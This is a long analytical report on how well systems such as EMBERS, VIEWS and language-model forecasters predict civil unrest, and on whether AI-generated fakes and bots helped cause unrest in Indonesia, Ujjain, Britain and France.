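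The team also tested EMBERS on surprising events alone. For each country, group and reason for protest, they used the previous three months to calculate an expected number of protests, and kept the cases where the actual number was more than five standard deviations away. These included 13 national surges, among them Brazil in June 2013 and Mexico in October 2014. EMBERS found a larger share of these protests than the simple comparison model did. This is good evidence that it could detect a surge that could not be predicted from past protests alone, but because the test counts whole months, a system could miss the first week of an uprising and still do well on the rest of the month.

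Unrest set off by a viral fake counts as spontaneous. The grievance may be familiar, but only the people who made the clip can know when it will appear, and they have no reason to announce it. Even a forecaster who spots the clip early has to distinguish events that trigger unrest from those that don't, which Muthiah and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. If the first night of unrest leads people to call for more, the later protests are planned, and a system can find them. Judging by EMBERS's record, a forecasting system would probably miss the first night and give some warning of the following ones.

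### Why tests on past data look better

Some researchers report much better results on the same problem. *Early Warning Analysis for Social Diffusion Events* (2012) describes an algorithm that used blog posts to distinguish triggers that led to large protests from triggers that did not. One of its main clues was how widely a discussion had spread across separate communities of bloggers. The algorithm classified every case correctly.

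There are two reasons not to expect these results in live use. The researchers chose a small number of well-known cases after the outcomes were clear, whereas a live system would have to judge every angry video and unpopular decision as it appeared. And for the triggers that led to protests, the algorithm received posts from an eight-week period that ended two weeks before the protests began, which only someone who already knew the start date could choose.

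Researchers also tend to study places and periods with a lot of unrest, because they need enough events to train a model. This raises precision, the share of warnings that are correct, even if the model itself is no better. For example, a model might issue warnings on 80% of protest days and 10% of quiet days. In a turbulent period of 100 days, 40 of them with protests, it would give 32 correct warnings and 6 false alarms, a precision of 84%. In a calmer place with 40 protest days in 1,000, it would give 32 correct warnings and 96 false alarms, a precision of 25%.

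Macis, Tagliapietra and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the trend*, used a different approach that does not need many past events. Their model learns to compress and reconstruct data from ordinary days in a country. When it reconstructs a new day badly, the day is unusual, and the model flags it as a possible sign of unrest. They used two databases of news events and left out social media, partly because they believed that organisers had moved from Twitter to Telegram. They tested the model on three past cases, including the outbreak of violence in Sri Lanka on 9 May 2022, and found the results promising. Testing on three known crises can show that the model detects crises, but not how often it raises false alarms.

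A model can also score well on an easier task than the one its users care about. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.95 for its best model on data from 2000 to 2023. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with an event than to one without. Each case was one country in one year, about 11% of cases had an instability event, and the most important predictors included population size and income per person. A model can do well on such a test by ranking large, poor countries above small, rich ones, but that ranking doesn't help users predict the week in which unrest will occur.

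Language models are harder to test on past events, because they may have read about the outcome during training, or their search tool may return an article written after the forecast date. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one test on past questions in which a model's Brier score was 0.108, slightly better than the 0.111 of expert human forecasters. The researchers who ran that test found such leaks in only 1.65% of search results, but a single article that reports the outcome is enough to invalidate the forecast on that question.

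Phillips, Dowling and colleagues (2017), in *Using Social Media To Predict the Future*, reviewed a decade of attempts to forecast real events from posts. They found many positive results, but little agreement on how to evaluate them and few that carried over to new settings. They contrast two football studies that used tweets. One tried to predict the winners of matches at the 2014 World Cup and did no better than chance in the early rounds. The other predicted when matches would take place to within eight hours, up to six days ahead. Fans know when a match starts but not who will win, just as people who post about a march often know its date but not whether it will become a riot.

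### What the systems of 2025 and 2026 forecast

Few researchers have followed EMBERS in forecasting protests. Oswald notes that armed conflict, by contrast, has global and regional models that produce forecasts for months or shorter periods. His own models forecast protests using edits to Wikipedia pages. He trained them on some years and tested them on four others. Even the models that used only the edits, without data on past protests, did fairly well. His models forecast whether a country would have any protest in a given month about as well as similar models forecast armed conflict.

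All of Oswald's models made larger errors for 2019, a year of mass protest in which crowds helped to bring down the rulers of Algeria and Sudan. Larger numbers of protests naturally produce larger errors, and measures of whether the forecasts rose and fell with the real counts held up better. Still, the errors were largest in the kind of year when a warning would have been most valuable. There was a similar pattern in research on armed conflict, where The Loop's *Using Wikipedia for conflict forecasting* reports that a model based on Wikipedia page views was most useful for gradual escalation and less useful for sudden, sharp changes.

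The systems that governments and aid agencies use today mostly forecast war. ACLED's Conflict Alert System (CAST), for example, does not forecast protests or riots. ACLED publishes accuracy measures for its earlier forecasts alongside each new one. According to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026), CAST correctly predicted that the Brazilian state of Ceará would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. This prediction is impressive, but ACLED's chief data scientist chose it as an example, so it cannot show how often the model is right.

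The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts battle deaths up to three years ahead. PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of ten in 2023. Wars often last for years, so repeating the previous year's list might also do fairly well. PRIO says the forecasts tend to be too low. For 2026, the model forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, less than half the number already recorded there in 2025 when PRIO published the forecast.

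RAND, an American research organisation, completed a system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting in February 2026. When The Economist asked it about a popular uprising in Iran, it gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. Many experts would have given a lower figure. The system used no classified information, and RAND staff did not make the checks on its inputs and answer that they normally make for a government client. One outcome cannot show whether the system is accurate; that would take a long series of such forecasts. RAND has since closed a separate programme that pooled the forecasts of several thousand people and kept a public record of each forecaster's accuracy.

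Corrado Scognamillo, of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit, told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only once violence is under way. He considers all models unreliable for predicting the onset of a new conflict, because the data often miss what sets off a crisis. For instance, a change in how people see inequality may matter more than a rise in inequality itself. Scognamillo was talking about armed conflict, but EMBERS's record in Brazil fits what he describes. Oswald's explanation is that models that rely heavily on past violence tend to predict calm until violence has begun.

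In the same article, Jack Rooney, who runs an intelligence firm in Dubai, says disinformation campaigns are making social media a worse guide to the future. He gives no measurements, and the EMBERS accuracy results could not capture this effect because they date from years before generative AI was widely available.

| System | What it forecasts | How researchers tested it | Does the test cover unrest? |
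|---|---|---|---|
| EMBERS | Protests by city and day | Live, with MITRE as independent evaluator | Yes |
| Oswald's Wikipedia model | Protests by country and month, in autocracies | Past years withheld from training | Yes, but not by city or day |
| Macis and colleagues' model | Unusual days in a country | Three past cases | Partly |
| CAST | Battles, explosions and attacks on civilians | Live, with accuracy published by ACLED | No |
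| VIEWS | Deaths in battle | Live, with results published by PRIO | No |
| RAND's system | Answers to single questions, such as regime change in Iran | No published series of results in The Economist's account | No |

### Language models against expert forecasters

General-purpose language models have improved quickly at forecasting. ForecastBench, a test that constantly adds new questions about future events, compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters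 on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines the forecasts of several models.

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself says that its estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

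The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answered the same 99 questions. The bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant. The score had been −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so the bots came close only by combining their forecasts. AI companies have released stronger models since then.

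These results cover all kinds of questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, but the type of question matters when forecasting unrest. About half of ForecastBench's question types come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where a price or a crowd forecast already exists. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August and found that none had clearly beaten the market price it received with the question. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A forecaster can do very well on these questions by staying near the price, but there is no market price to follow for an event such as a teachers' march in Rosario next Saturday.

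ForecastBench's other questions are a closer match. The institute generates them automatically from public data, including ACLED's event counts, and AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on them in May 2026, earlier than on the market questions. The institute suggests that models may have an advantage here because the questions mostly require looking up data and establishing base rates. A language model may therefore be very good at estimating how many protests a province will have in an ordinary month, as EMBERS's simple comparison model was. But the published rankings combine the ACLED questions with others on share prices and economic statistics, so they don't show how well a model would do in a month like June 2013 in Brazil.

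## Has AI-generated content caused unrest?

Forecasting unrest driven by AI-generated content only makes sense if such content does drive unrest, and most of the evidence on that comes from individual cases. Content that appeared only after the first crowd gathered can't have started the unrest. A video posted earlier may have started it, or may have been one of hundreds of angry posts that week, so it helps to ask what else could explain the event.

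Upload dates can mislead researchers about whether an image contributed to unrest. On 13 September 2025 an anti-immigration rally in London ended in clashes with police, and Indian news outlets illustrated their reports with a picture of a huge crowd waving British flags. According to Annie Lab's *This image used in news reports on London protest likely AI-generated* (2025), the picture contained something like the Arc de Triomphe and had already been online for two weeks. A researcher going by the upload date alone would list it among the possible causes of the clashes, but nobody could have passed it off as a picture of the rally until the rally had taken place.

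### A fake clip and real anger in Indonesia

On 7 August 2025 Indonesia's finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, said in a speech that people often complained about the low pay of teachers and lecturers, and asked whether the state should cover all of their pay or the public should contribute. A clip then spread in which she appeared to call teachers a burden on the state. She denied saying it, according to Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025), but less than two weeks later a crowd broke into her house.

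| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | The minister gives the speech |
| Mid-August | The fake clip spreads |
| 19 August | News outlets report her denial |
| 25 August | Mass protests begin over lawmakers' pay and benefits |
| 28 August | A police vehicle runs over and kills Affan Kurniawan, a motorcycle taxi driver |
| 30 August | Crowds start looting lawmakers' homes |
| 31 August | Looters enter the minister's home |

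The clip came before the first protest, so it could have been a cause. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People*, Ika Idris, who co-directs a research hub on data and democracy at Monash University, argues that it helped to mobilise people. Many Indonesians already felt that the elite looked down on them, and the clip linked that feeling to a particular minister and a sentence they could share. Even university professors shared it. The minister's denial made little difference, because viewers cared less about whether she had said it than about whether it was the kind of thing a minister would say.

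Idris's team analysed 13,780 original posts drawn from nearly 10 million online conversations. Anger was the most common emotion, at 47.3%, and it peaked on 28–30 August, as the protests were escalating. The analysis shows that people were angry online and on the streets at the same time, but not that the clip sent anyone onto the streets. The peak also coincided with the driver's death, which would explain it without the clip. Two of the popular hashtags that Idris quotes called for the abolition of parliament and accused the police of killing people, and neither was about teachers.

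People had plenty of other reasons to protest, and some would very likely have marched on 25 August even if the clip had never existed. CSIS's *Indonesia Protests Amid Economic Anxieties and Police Violence* (2025) lists rising rice prices, spending cuts and earlier waves of protest in August 2024 and February 2025. *Angry mobs ransack, loot Indonesian officials’ homes as unrest escalates* (Suhenda, 2025) identifies the main trigger as a housing allowance of 50 million rupiah (about $3,000) a month for each member of the House of Representatives.

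The clip may have had more influence on which houses people attacked. Crowds also attacked the homes of four lawmakers. One had called people who wanted to dissolve the House the dumbest in the world, one had defended the allowance, and two had danced at a session of the national assembly. Someone had also re-uploaded a real video of one of the dancers with a caption that falsely linked it to the row over pay. These four attacks can be explained without a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person). The minister was not a lawmaker, so the row over the allowance explains the attack on her house less well. The clip is a plausible reason, but so is her real remark about teachers' pay, which had also angered people.

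Indonesia in 2025 is one of the best candidates for unrest that AI content helped to cause, yet its most famous fake, the clip of the minister, may not have been made with AI. The minister called it a deepfake, but she also explained that someone had spliced together parts of her real speech, which anyone can do with ordinary editing software.

### Ujjain and the police account

In Ujjain, a city in central India, the authorities were widening a road for the Simhastha, a huge Hindu festival due in 2028. More than 80 buildings stood in the way, including part of a mosque, the Shahi Masjid. That part measured about 9 feet by 4, according to *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive; 10 Booked, 2,500 Police Deployed* (Mehta, 2026). As its removal began on 28 September 2026, a crowd threw stones at police, who responded with tear gas and batons. Six officers were hurt.

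Nai Dunia (2026), a Hindi newspaper, describes the hours before the clash. Police took up positions on Sunday night, and diggers were ready. Late that night the mosque committee agreed to remove the part on its own. On Monday morning the city's qazi, a senior Muslim cleric, released a video in which he accepted the road-widening and asked people to stay at home. The committee started work, rumours spread, and by about 10 a.m. people were breaking through the barricades.

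The police blamed online posts, according to Jagran (2026), another Hindi newspaper. They said people had shared AI-generated pictures and videos along with false claims that the whole mosque would be demolished. Some posts compared the work to the destruction of the Babri Masjid, a mosque in Ayodhya, by a Hindu crowd in 1992, which led to deadly riots across India. Others urged people to come and stop the work. One Instagram message, posted on 27 September, asked people to gather at the square near the mosque.

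If the police are right, the false content came before the clash and concerned what people were angry about. That makes a stronger case than Indonesia's, where the clip was about teachers and the protests were about lawmakers. But the post that Jagran dates to the day before the clash was a call to gather, not an AI image. Anyone could have typed the false claim that the whole building would be demolished, and residents could see the diggers. Their fears of wider damage were also partly justified, since Nai Dunia later reported that a minaret had fallen and the roof had been damaged during the removal.

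The police also stood to benefit from the explanation that outsiders with AI tools caused the clash, because it gave people less reason to ask whether officials handled the demolition badly or the police used too much force. Nai Dunia asked in its headline whether the clash was an intelligence failure or a planned provocation, and the AI explanation favours the second answer.

On the first day, police named 10 people, five of them social media influencers, in a criminal case. By 1 October, according to a later Nai Dunia report, they had opened eight cases against 34 people, arrested 24 of them, and had more than 100 Instagram and Facebook accounts and pages blocked. They searched the phones and call records of those arrested and watched the area within about 500 metres of the mosque with eight drones and more than 100 cameras. They were still trying to find out who had made the inflammatory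 material. Blocking the accounts may have calmed the city, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to check which posts contained AI images and when they appeared.

The most useful warning signs in Ujjain were a demolition with a known date and a public call to gather. Software that searches for announcements, like the planned-protest model in EMBERS, could have detected such a call without checking whether any image was fake. The police had enough warning to send officers the night before, but the clash still happened.

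### Two British cases

A fake recording of the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, spread in the days before Armistice Day, 11 November 2023, when Britain remembers its war dead. An imitation of Khan's voice spoke dismissively of the remembrance events and gave priority to a large pro-Palestinian march due the same day. On the day, far-right counter-protesters fought police near the Cenotaph, the national war memorial, and police arrested more than 100 people. Khan later said the recording had nearly caused serious disorder.

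The recording may have brought extra people to central London, but there is no way to tell them apart from those who would have come anyway. It came before the gathering and was likely to anger the people who gathered, but they already had other reasons to come. Politicians had been arguing for days about whether the march should go ahead, the home secretary had called pro-Palestinian demonstrations "hate marches", and far-right figures had urged supporters to protect the Cenotaph.

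The 2024 UK riots followed a false rumour. On 29 July a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport. Within hours, people were sharing an invented name for him and claiming that he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had come by boat. A website that looked like a news channel repeated the name. Police had already said that the suspect came from Lancashire and was born in Cardiff, but they did not release his real name because he was under 18. The next evening a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport and injured more than 50 police officers. Riots spread to other towns and cities over the following week.

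Within hours of the Southport attack, an account on X posted an AI-generated picture of bearded men in Muslim dress, one of them holding a knife, outside Parliament behind a crying child. The picture came before the first riot, so its timing does not rule it out as a cause. But it did not identify the attacker or show where to gather. The rumour supplied a culprit, and posts announcing a protest in Southport gave a time and place. The rumour would have given the crowd a supposed reason to go to the mosque even without the picture, but it is much less clear why they would have chosen a mosque without the rumour. People probably made and shared both the picture and the AI-generated songs that Stockwell describes because they were already angry.

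### France, where the fakes followed the riots

The French protests of 2026 began in mid-September, when pupils began blocking their schools to demand more money for education, and young people and trade unions held their first joint march on 6 October, according to Mauvy (2026), in *Les manifestations en France ont-elles été pilotées par des acteurs étrangers ?*. The movement also took up the cost of living. On 17 October a national day of protest turned into riots in Paris and other cities.

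Much of the well-known fake content came after that. The most famous item was a picture of an elderly couple in their underwear in Paris, supposedly robbed of their clothes by masked rioters. Zaki (2026), in *Fake et intox record ont cherché à ternir les manifs en France*, reports that it reached 10 million views, and a journalist on the news channel BFMTV repeated the story. Tools that detect digital watermarks showed that AI had made the picture. Paris prosecutors had received no complaint and had no evidence of such an attack, and Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) also describes the incident as unconfirmed. Lee and Summers' *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* reports that a fake video of migrants hanging flags on the Eiffel Tower had more than six million views on X.

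Some AI images may be a few days older than the riots. Loupia (2026), in *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées*, writes that since mid-October popular accounts had been mixing real photos of the protests with AI-made ones, which elected officials and a police union then shared. One showed a girl holding a sign full of spelling mistakes, and another the Pink Panther in front of a riot police van. These images mocked or illustrated a movement that was already a month old, and are unlikely to have persuaded anyone to riot.

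People misled others about the riots without using AI. Lee and Summers found that people had relabelled a genuine video of thieves emptying a Nike store in Los Angeles in 2023 as footage from France. They also found that people had taken a clip of street vendors in Madrid, posted on 12 October, and later passed it off as a sale of looted goods. On 24 October the channel CNews showed protesters in Albania putting on masks and described them as future rioters in Paris. The same day Franceinfo presented footage of water cannon in Albania as live pictures from Lyon. Both channels corrected themselves within about 15 minutes.

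Foreign governments and their supporters also posted about the protests. An internal EU analysis of 7–21 October, seen by Reuters, described a covert Russian network that posted videos in the style of Western news outlets, some falsely claiming that migrants had raped protesters. The analysts found no evidence that Russia or anyone else had started or escalated the protests, according to The Straits Times' *Covert Russian network exploited French riots on social media, EU report says* (2026). In the French foreign ministry's count of views on X for 16–18 October, people who posted openly under their own names reached the largest audiences. The ten most-viewed posts from accounts linked to the American MAGA movement had more than 49 million views, compared with more than 35 million for the top ten from Israeli officials, media and influencers and 2.8 million for the top ten pro-Russian posts.

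Much of this material was probably meant for readers outside France. *Comment des acteurs étrangers ont attisé la colère autour des manifestations* (Saillofest, 2026) found that about 3% of French-language posts on the unrest between 11 and 18 October blamed migrants or Islam, compared with nearly 19% of English-language posts. People abroad who share a fake picture of Paris add to its view count but not to the crowds there.

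The timing is less clear for foreign amplification than for the elderly couple. Saillofest reports that Alliance4Europe, an anti-disinformation group, found foreign actors spreading distorted stories before and during the violence of 17 October. But in the preface to Alliance4Europe's *EU Unrest Report* (2026), the disinformation researcher David Colon writes that the protests were French in origin, with French demands, and that no foreign actor organised them. He adds that a pro-Russian operation called Matryoshka published ten false stories under the names of ten media outlets on 19 October, two days after the riots.

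The fakes that followed 17 October came before the next round of protests, so they could have made it worse. On 24 October police made 1,314 arrests across France by a provisional count, half the 2,628 of the week before. Arrests depend on police tactics as well as crowd behaviour, but these figures are no sign that a week of viral fakes produced a bigger riot.

Fake content has followed real unrest elsewhere too. Euronews (2026) describes fakes that exaggerated the violence in Paris on a Saturday night at the end of May 2026, including a supposed video of the Eiffel Tower on fire. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) found that people had used AI-generated content and old footage to make farmers' protests look bigger than they were. The order was especially clear in the French riots of 2023. According to Alt News, a passer-by took a real video of police shooting Nahel Merzouk,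 a 17-year-old driver, then violent protests broke out, and misleading images followed.

### When people call real footage fake

On 21 October 2026 President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of exploiting the riots and said that AI-generated images had shown scenes that never happened in France. According to ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), he did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false. Such images did exist, including the picture of the elderly couple. But many videos of looting and clashes were genuine, and viewers could not tell from his remark alone which ones to doubt.

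As people learn that convincing fakes exist, anyone caught on a genuine recording can more easily claim that it is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this problem the liar's dividend in 2019. Suppose a witness films police beating a protester, and a minister replies that AI fakes are circulating. The minister has not said that this video is fake and doesn't have to prove anything. The witness now has to defend the recording, and the beating gets less attention. The newsletter commentary *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests a reasonable standard: officials who call footage fake should name the clip, explain how they checked it and correct themselves if they were wrong.

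Experiments suggest that such denials can work. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults real political scandals along with invented responses from the politicians involved. False claims that a story was misinformation raised support for the politician when people had read about the scandal, but did little when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before anyone could generate a convincing video in minutes, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

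People can also dismiss real footage by mistake. During the 2023 riots, a widely shared video showed a firefighter in front of a burnt building that then collapsed. A community note, a correction written by Twitter users, attributed the collapse to a gas explosion in Paris the month before. Full Fact's *Twitter community note about video of building collapsing in France is wrong* traced the video to Montargis, about 60 miles from Paris, on 30 June, after the riots had begun. Nobody had mentioned AI, but a researcher who trusted the note would have left a real event out of the event record.

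Whole protests can lose credibility in the same way. In October 2026 some French social media users claimed that foreign powers were running the student movement, and cited an article on the Fox News website. Mauvy points out that Fox had described how foreign media used the protests, not how foreigners had organised them. The claim gave people a way to dismiss the protests without discussing school budgets.

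### What it would take to measure the effect

The accounts of Indonesia, Ujjain and France give views, posts and dates, but none estimates how many people synthetic content brought onto the streets. Researchers have better estimates for social networks as a whole, as in the Russian study of VK. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, 2021) found that when anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased in Germany, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. This difference disappeared during major internet and Facebook outages. Outages are unrelated to how people feel about refugees, so this is good evidence that social media contributed to the attacks. The result concerns all the posts people saw, real and false, rather than AI-generated content.

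Measuring the effect of one clip is harder. Suppose a fake video spreads widely in 20 towns, 10 of which have riots, and hardly at all in 80 others, 8 of which have riots. The riot rate is 50% in the first group and 10% in the second, but, as with VK, existing anger could explain both the sharing and the riots. To separate the video's effect from that of the anger, researchers would need towns that did not get the video for an unrelated reason, such as a local outage. They would also need to know where the viewers lived, which public view counts do not show.

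Showing that AI made a difference also requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Without AI, the people who made the fake might have used an old video, a false caption or a rumour instead. In Indonesia a false caption had a similar effect, and in Southport a made-up name was enough to stir unrest. AI may matter more because it lets people make many fakes quickly and cheaply than because of any single clip. If so, studying famous clips one at a time would miss most of its effect.

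### Why "driven by AI" is hard to settle as a forecast question

A forecast question needs a rule for deciding afterward whether the answer was yes or no. The question "Will there be AI-driven unrest in France in October?" has no such rule, and different rules would give different answers for the same events.

| Case | AI content about the event circulated | Officials blamed AI content for the unrest | The unrest would not have happened without AI content |
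|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2025 | Probably, though the famous clip may be a splice | No, the minister only called the clip a deepfake | Very unlikely |
| Ujjain, 2026 | Yes, according to police | Yes | Unproven |
| London, 2023 | Yes | The mayor came close to saying so | Unlikely |
| Southport, 2024 | Yes | No, the focus was on the false rumour | Unlikely |
| France, 2026 | Yes | No, Macron blamed it for a false picture of the riots | Very unlikely |

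If the rule requires only that AI content circulated, almost every large protest will now count, and the question becomes whether a large protest will happen. If the rule requires that the unrest would not have happened otherwise, nobody can check it, and the answer will nearly always be no. If the rule relies on official statements, the answer depends partly on what the police choose to say, and officials who want to distract from their own mistakes can change it from no to yes.

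The rule for counting unrest as AI-driven can affect a forecast more than the estimated chance of unrest. Suppose a city has a 20% chance of a riot next month. If a riot happens, assume a 95% chance that AI content about it circulates, a 30% chance that officials blame AI, and a 2% chance that anyone shows AI content was the decisive cause. The correct forecast for "AI-driven unrest" is then 19%, 6% or 0.4%, depending on which of these the rule requires. Two forecasters who agree on all these probabilities but use different rules could give answers that differ by a factor of almost 50.

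Fact-checkers can often spot a fake picture because it contains a watermark or a person with the wrong number of fingers, but AI-written text usually has no such marks. The first post that gave the Southport attacker a false name would look the same whether a person or an AI had written it. Any count of AI-driven unrest will therefore overrepresent cases with a striking picture or video.

A workable question would leave out "driven" and ask about things that people can look up, such as whether police will arrest at least 100 people at protests in a given city by a given date. A separate question could ask whether a named fact-checking organisation will identify an AI-made item about the same dispute that had a million views before the first gathering. The French picture of the elderly couple would not count under the second question because it appeared after the riots began. The Indonesian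 clip would count only if it had enough views and the fact-checkers decided it was a deepfake rather than a splice.

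## Which assumptions do synthetic posts and fake amplification break?

A system such as EMBERS counts posts, follows them from account to account or searches them for dates, without checking whether they are sincere. This works as long as most posts come from people writing about real things. That condition can be divided into seven assumptions. Fake content, or a platform's reaction to it, can undermine all of them, but some models depend on a given assumption much more than others do.

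| Assumption | Models that depend on it most |
|---|---|
| An account stands for a person | Volume-based, cascade |
| Posting costs its author something | Volume-based, planned-protest |
| Posts about a place concern real happenings there | Query-expansion, volume-based |
| Sources are independent | News-based models, language models, any system that combines sources |
| The relation learned in training still holds | Volume-based, cascade |
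| The event record is clean | History-only baseline, and any model trained on the record |
| The data feed continues | Every model that uses social media |

### Accounts and people

The volume-based model adds up posts, and the cascade model counts the people who pass a topic on. Both treat each additional active account as another interested person, which is wrong if the account is a bot (an account run wholly or partly by software).

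Estimates of how many accounts are bots vary widely. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of earlier research, puts them at 9–15% of Twitter users. Estimates for protests can be much higher. *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) classed about 4 in 10 accounts as bots in the Twitter discussions of France's Yellow Vest protests and Catalonia's 2017 independence referendum. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, 2026) classed between 42% and 55% of the most connected accounts in the Black Lives Matter discussion of 7–8 June 2020 as bots. But *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (2022) found few bots in the discussion of Chile's constitutional referendum when it applied strict criteria. *Political Bots and the Manipulation of Public Opinion in Venezuela*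 (Forelle, Howard and colleagues, 2015) traced less than 10% of retweets of Venezuelan politicians to bot-related software.

Much of this variation probably comes from how researchers define a bot. Detection software scores how automated each account's behaviour looks, and the researcher chooses the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.65 to 0.75 changed the result for Black Lives Matter by 13 percentage points. Very active campaigners and newspapers that post headlines automatically can both look like bots.

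A changing share of bots harms a forecast more than a high but stable one. If 40% of accounts were bots every day, a model trained on the daily counts would learn weights that allowed for it. But in the Black Lives Matter data, the share of interactions that were between two bots rose from about 42% at the June peak to about 68% in early September, when the discussion had shrunk by more than 90%. A model that had learned in June how many people 1,000 posts represented would have overestimated the number in September.

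Bots can be numerous without being influential. González-Bailón and De Domenico studied about 880,000 accounts in the French discussion and 630,000 in the Catalan one. Bots retweeted other accounts more than chance would predict, but other accounts retweeted bots only slightly more than they retweeted ordinary people. Verified accounts, which belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures, made up less than 1% of the total but received the most retweets by a wide margin, even after the researchers controlled for follower counts. Twitter then gave verification badges to accounts of public interest, but X now sells them, so they are a weaker guide to who is behind an account.

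This finding should be more reassuring to people who worry about bots influencing voters than to people who run a forecasting system, because a volume-based model counts a bot's retweet whether or not anyone reads it. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think*, González-Bailón says researchers would need further studies to find out whether bots have more effect when they hijack hashtags or game a platform's rankings. Those tactics are also the most likely to distort the counts a volume-based model uses.

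Other researchers attribute more influence to bots. *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter* (2018) analysed about 900,000 tweets from the start of a wave of protests in Iran and reports that bots influenced the discussion. In Chile, the few bots dominated some communities of accounts that retweeted one another. Both results concern what people saw and shared online, and neither shows that bots changed how many people protested in the streets.

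Li and colleagues measured how closely people's contacts were connected to one another in June 2020 and again in September. Those connections weakened more for people whose contacts had interacted more with bots, mainly if those people supported the movement. This is an association, and bots may gather around groups that are already about to drift apart. But if bots do weaken these ties, a surge in bot posts could come before a fall in protest, and a model that treats more posts as a sign of more mobilisation would wrongly predict a rise.

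### Cascades that start too fast

EMBERS's cascade model is particularly vulnerable to fake amplification because it relies on how a topic spreads. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) studied tweets from the 2019 British general election and defined accounts as coordinated if they retweeted unusually similar sets of posts. These accounts retweeted sooner than others, appeared nearer the start of each cascade and drew in slightly more people. A small group that always retweets within minutes can therefore make a topic look as if it is taking off, and the model would then raise its estimated probability of a protest the next day.

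In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) examined how well coordinated accounts were positioned in cascades from the same election. For each cascade, they calculated the maximum number of ordinary users that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached directly from the best possible positions. In large cascades, the real accounts often reached only about 10% of that maximum.

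The result was different for campaigns that Twitter had identified as state-backed. The researchers built a retweet network for each campaign and simulated how far a message would spread from the campaign's accounts, compared with the same number of accounts near the network's core. The campaign's accounts did as well or better in most of the Iranian campaigns and in one from Ecuador, but generally did worse in the Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns. The simulations estimate only how far a message could have travelled, but they suggest that a forecaster cannot apply one standard correction for coordinated accounts, because a correction that fits one campaign could be far too small for another.

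### When posts cost nothing

Part of a post's value as evidence comes from the effort or risk behind it. A person who calls for a march in an autocracy may go to prison, and even an angry comment takes a minute to write. EMBERS relied on this when its planned-protest model considered only tweets with at least 20 retweets, which meant that 20 people had each chosen to share the tweet. One person with 20 accounts can now meet the same requirement with almost no effort.

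Posting about protests can be profitable. Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026), a report from a Spanish fact-checking foundation, tracked 550 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-generated videos of supposed protests. The videos were linked to 18 countries and had more than 89 million views. The people running the accounts want followers because TikTok pays some popular accounts for their videos and other users buy accounts with large audiences. In Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026), someone who runs at least three of the accounts estimates the income at roughly $1,000 to $1,500 a month. One account posted support for both candidates in Chile's 2025 presidential election within hours.

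When people post for money, the number of posts depends on what earns money. A change in TikTok's payment rules could double or halve the number of protest videos from one month to the next while the public mood stayed the same. The account holder also told Maldita.es that they choose countries by following the news, so these videos should become more common after real unrest makes headlines. A model based on post volume would then count the same unrest twice.

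Some of the videos include calls for protests on specific dates. The planned-protest model is designed to detect such calls, but it cannot detect whether the person who posted one expects anyone to come.

### Protests that never took place

In September 2026, Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) reported on TikTok videos of huge crowds at protests in Germany, France, Italy, Ireland, Portugal and the United Kingdom. None of the protests had happened. *KI-Videos auf TikTok* (Wannenmacher, 2026), a German-language fact-check of the same videos, found that they had appeared over the previous four months and that some had more than 300,000 views.

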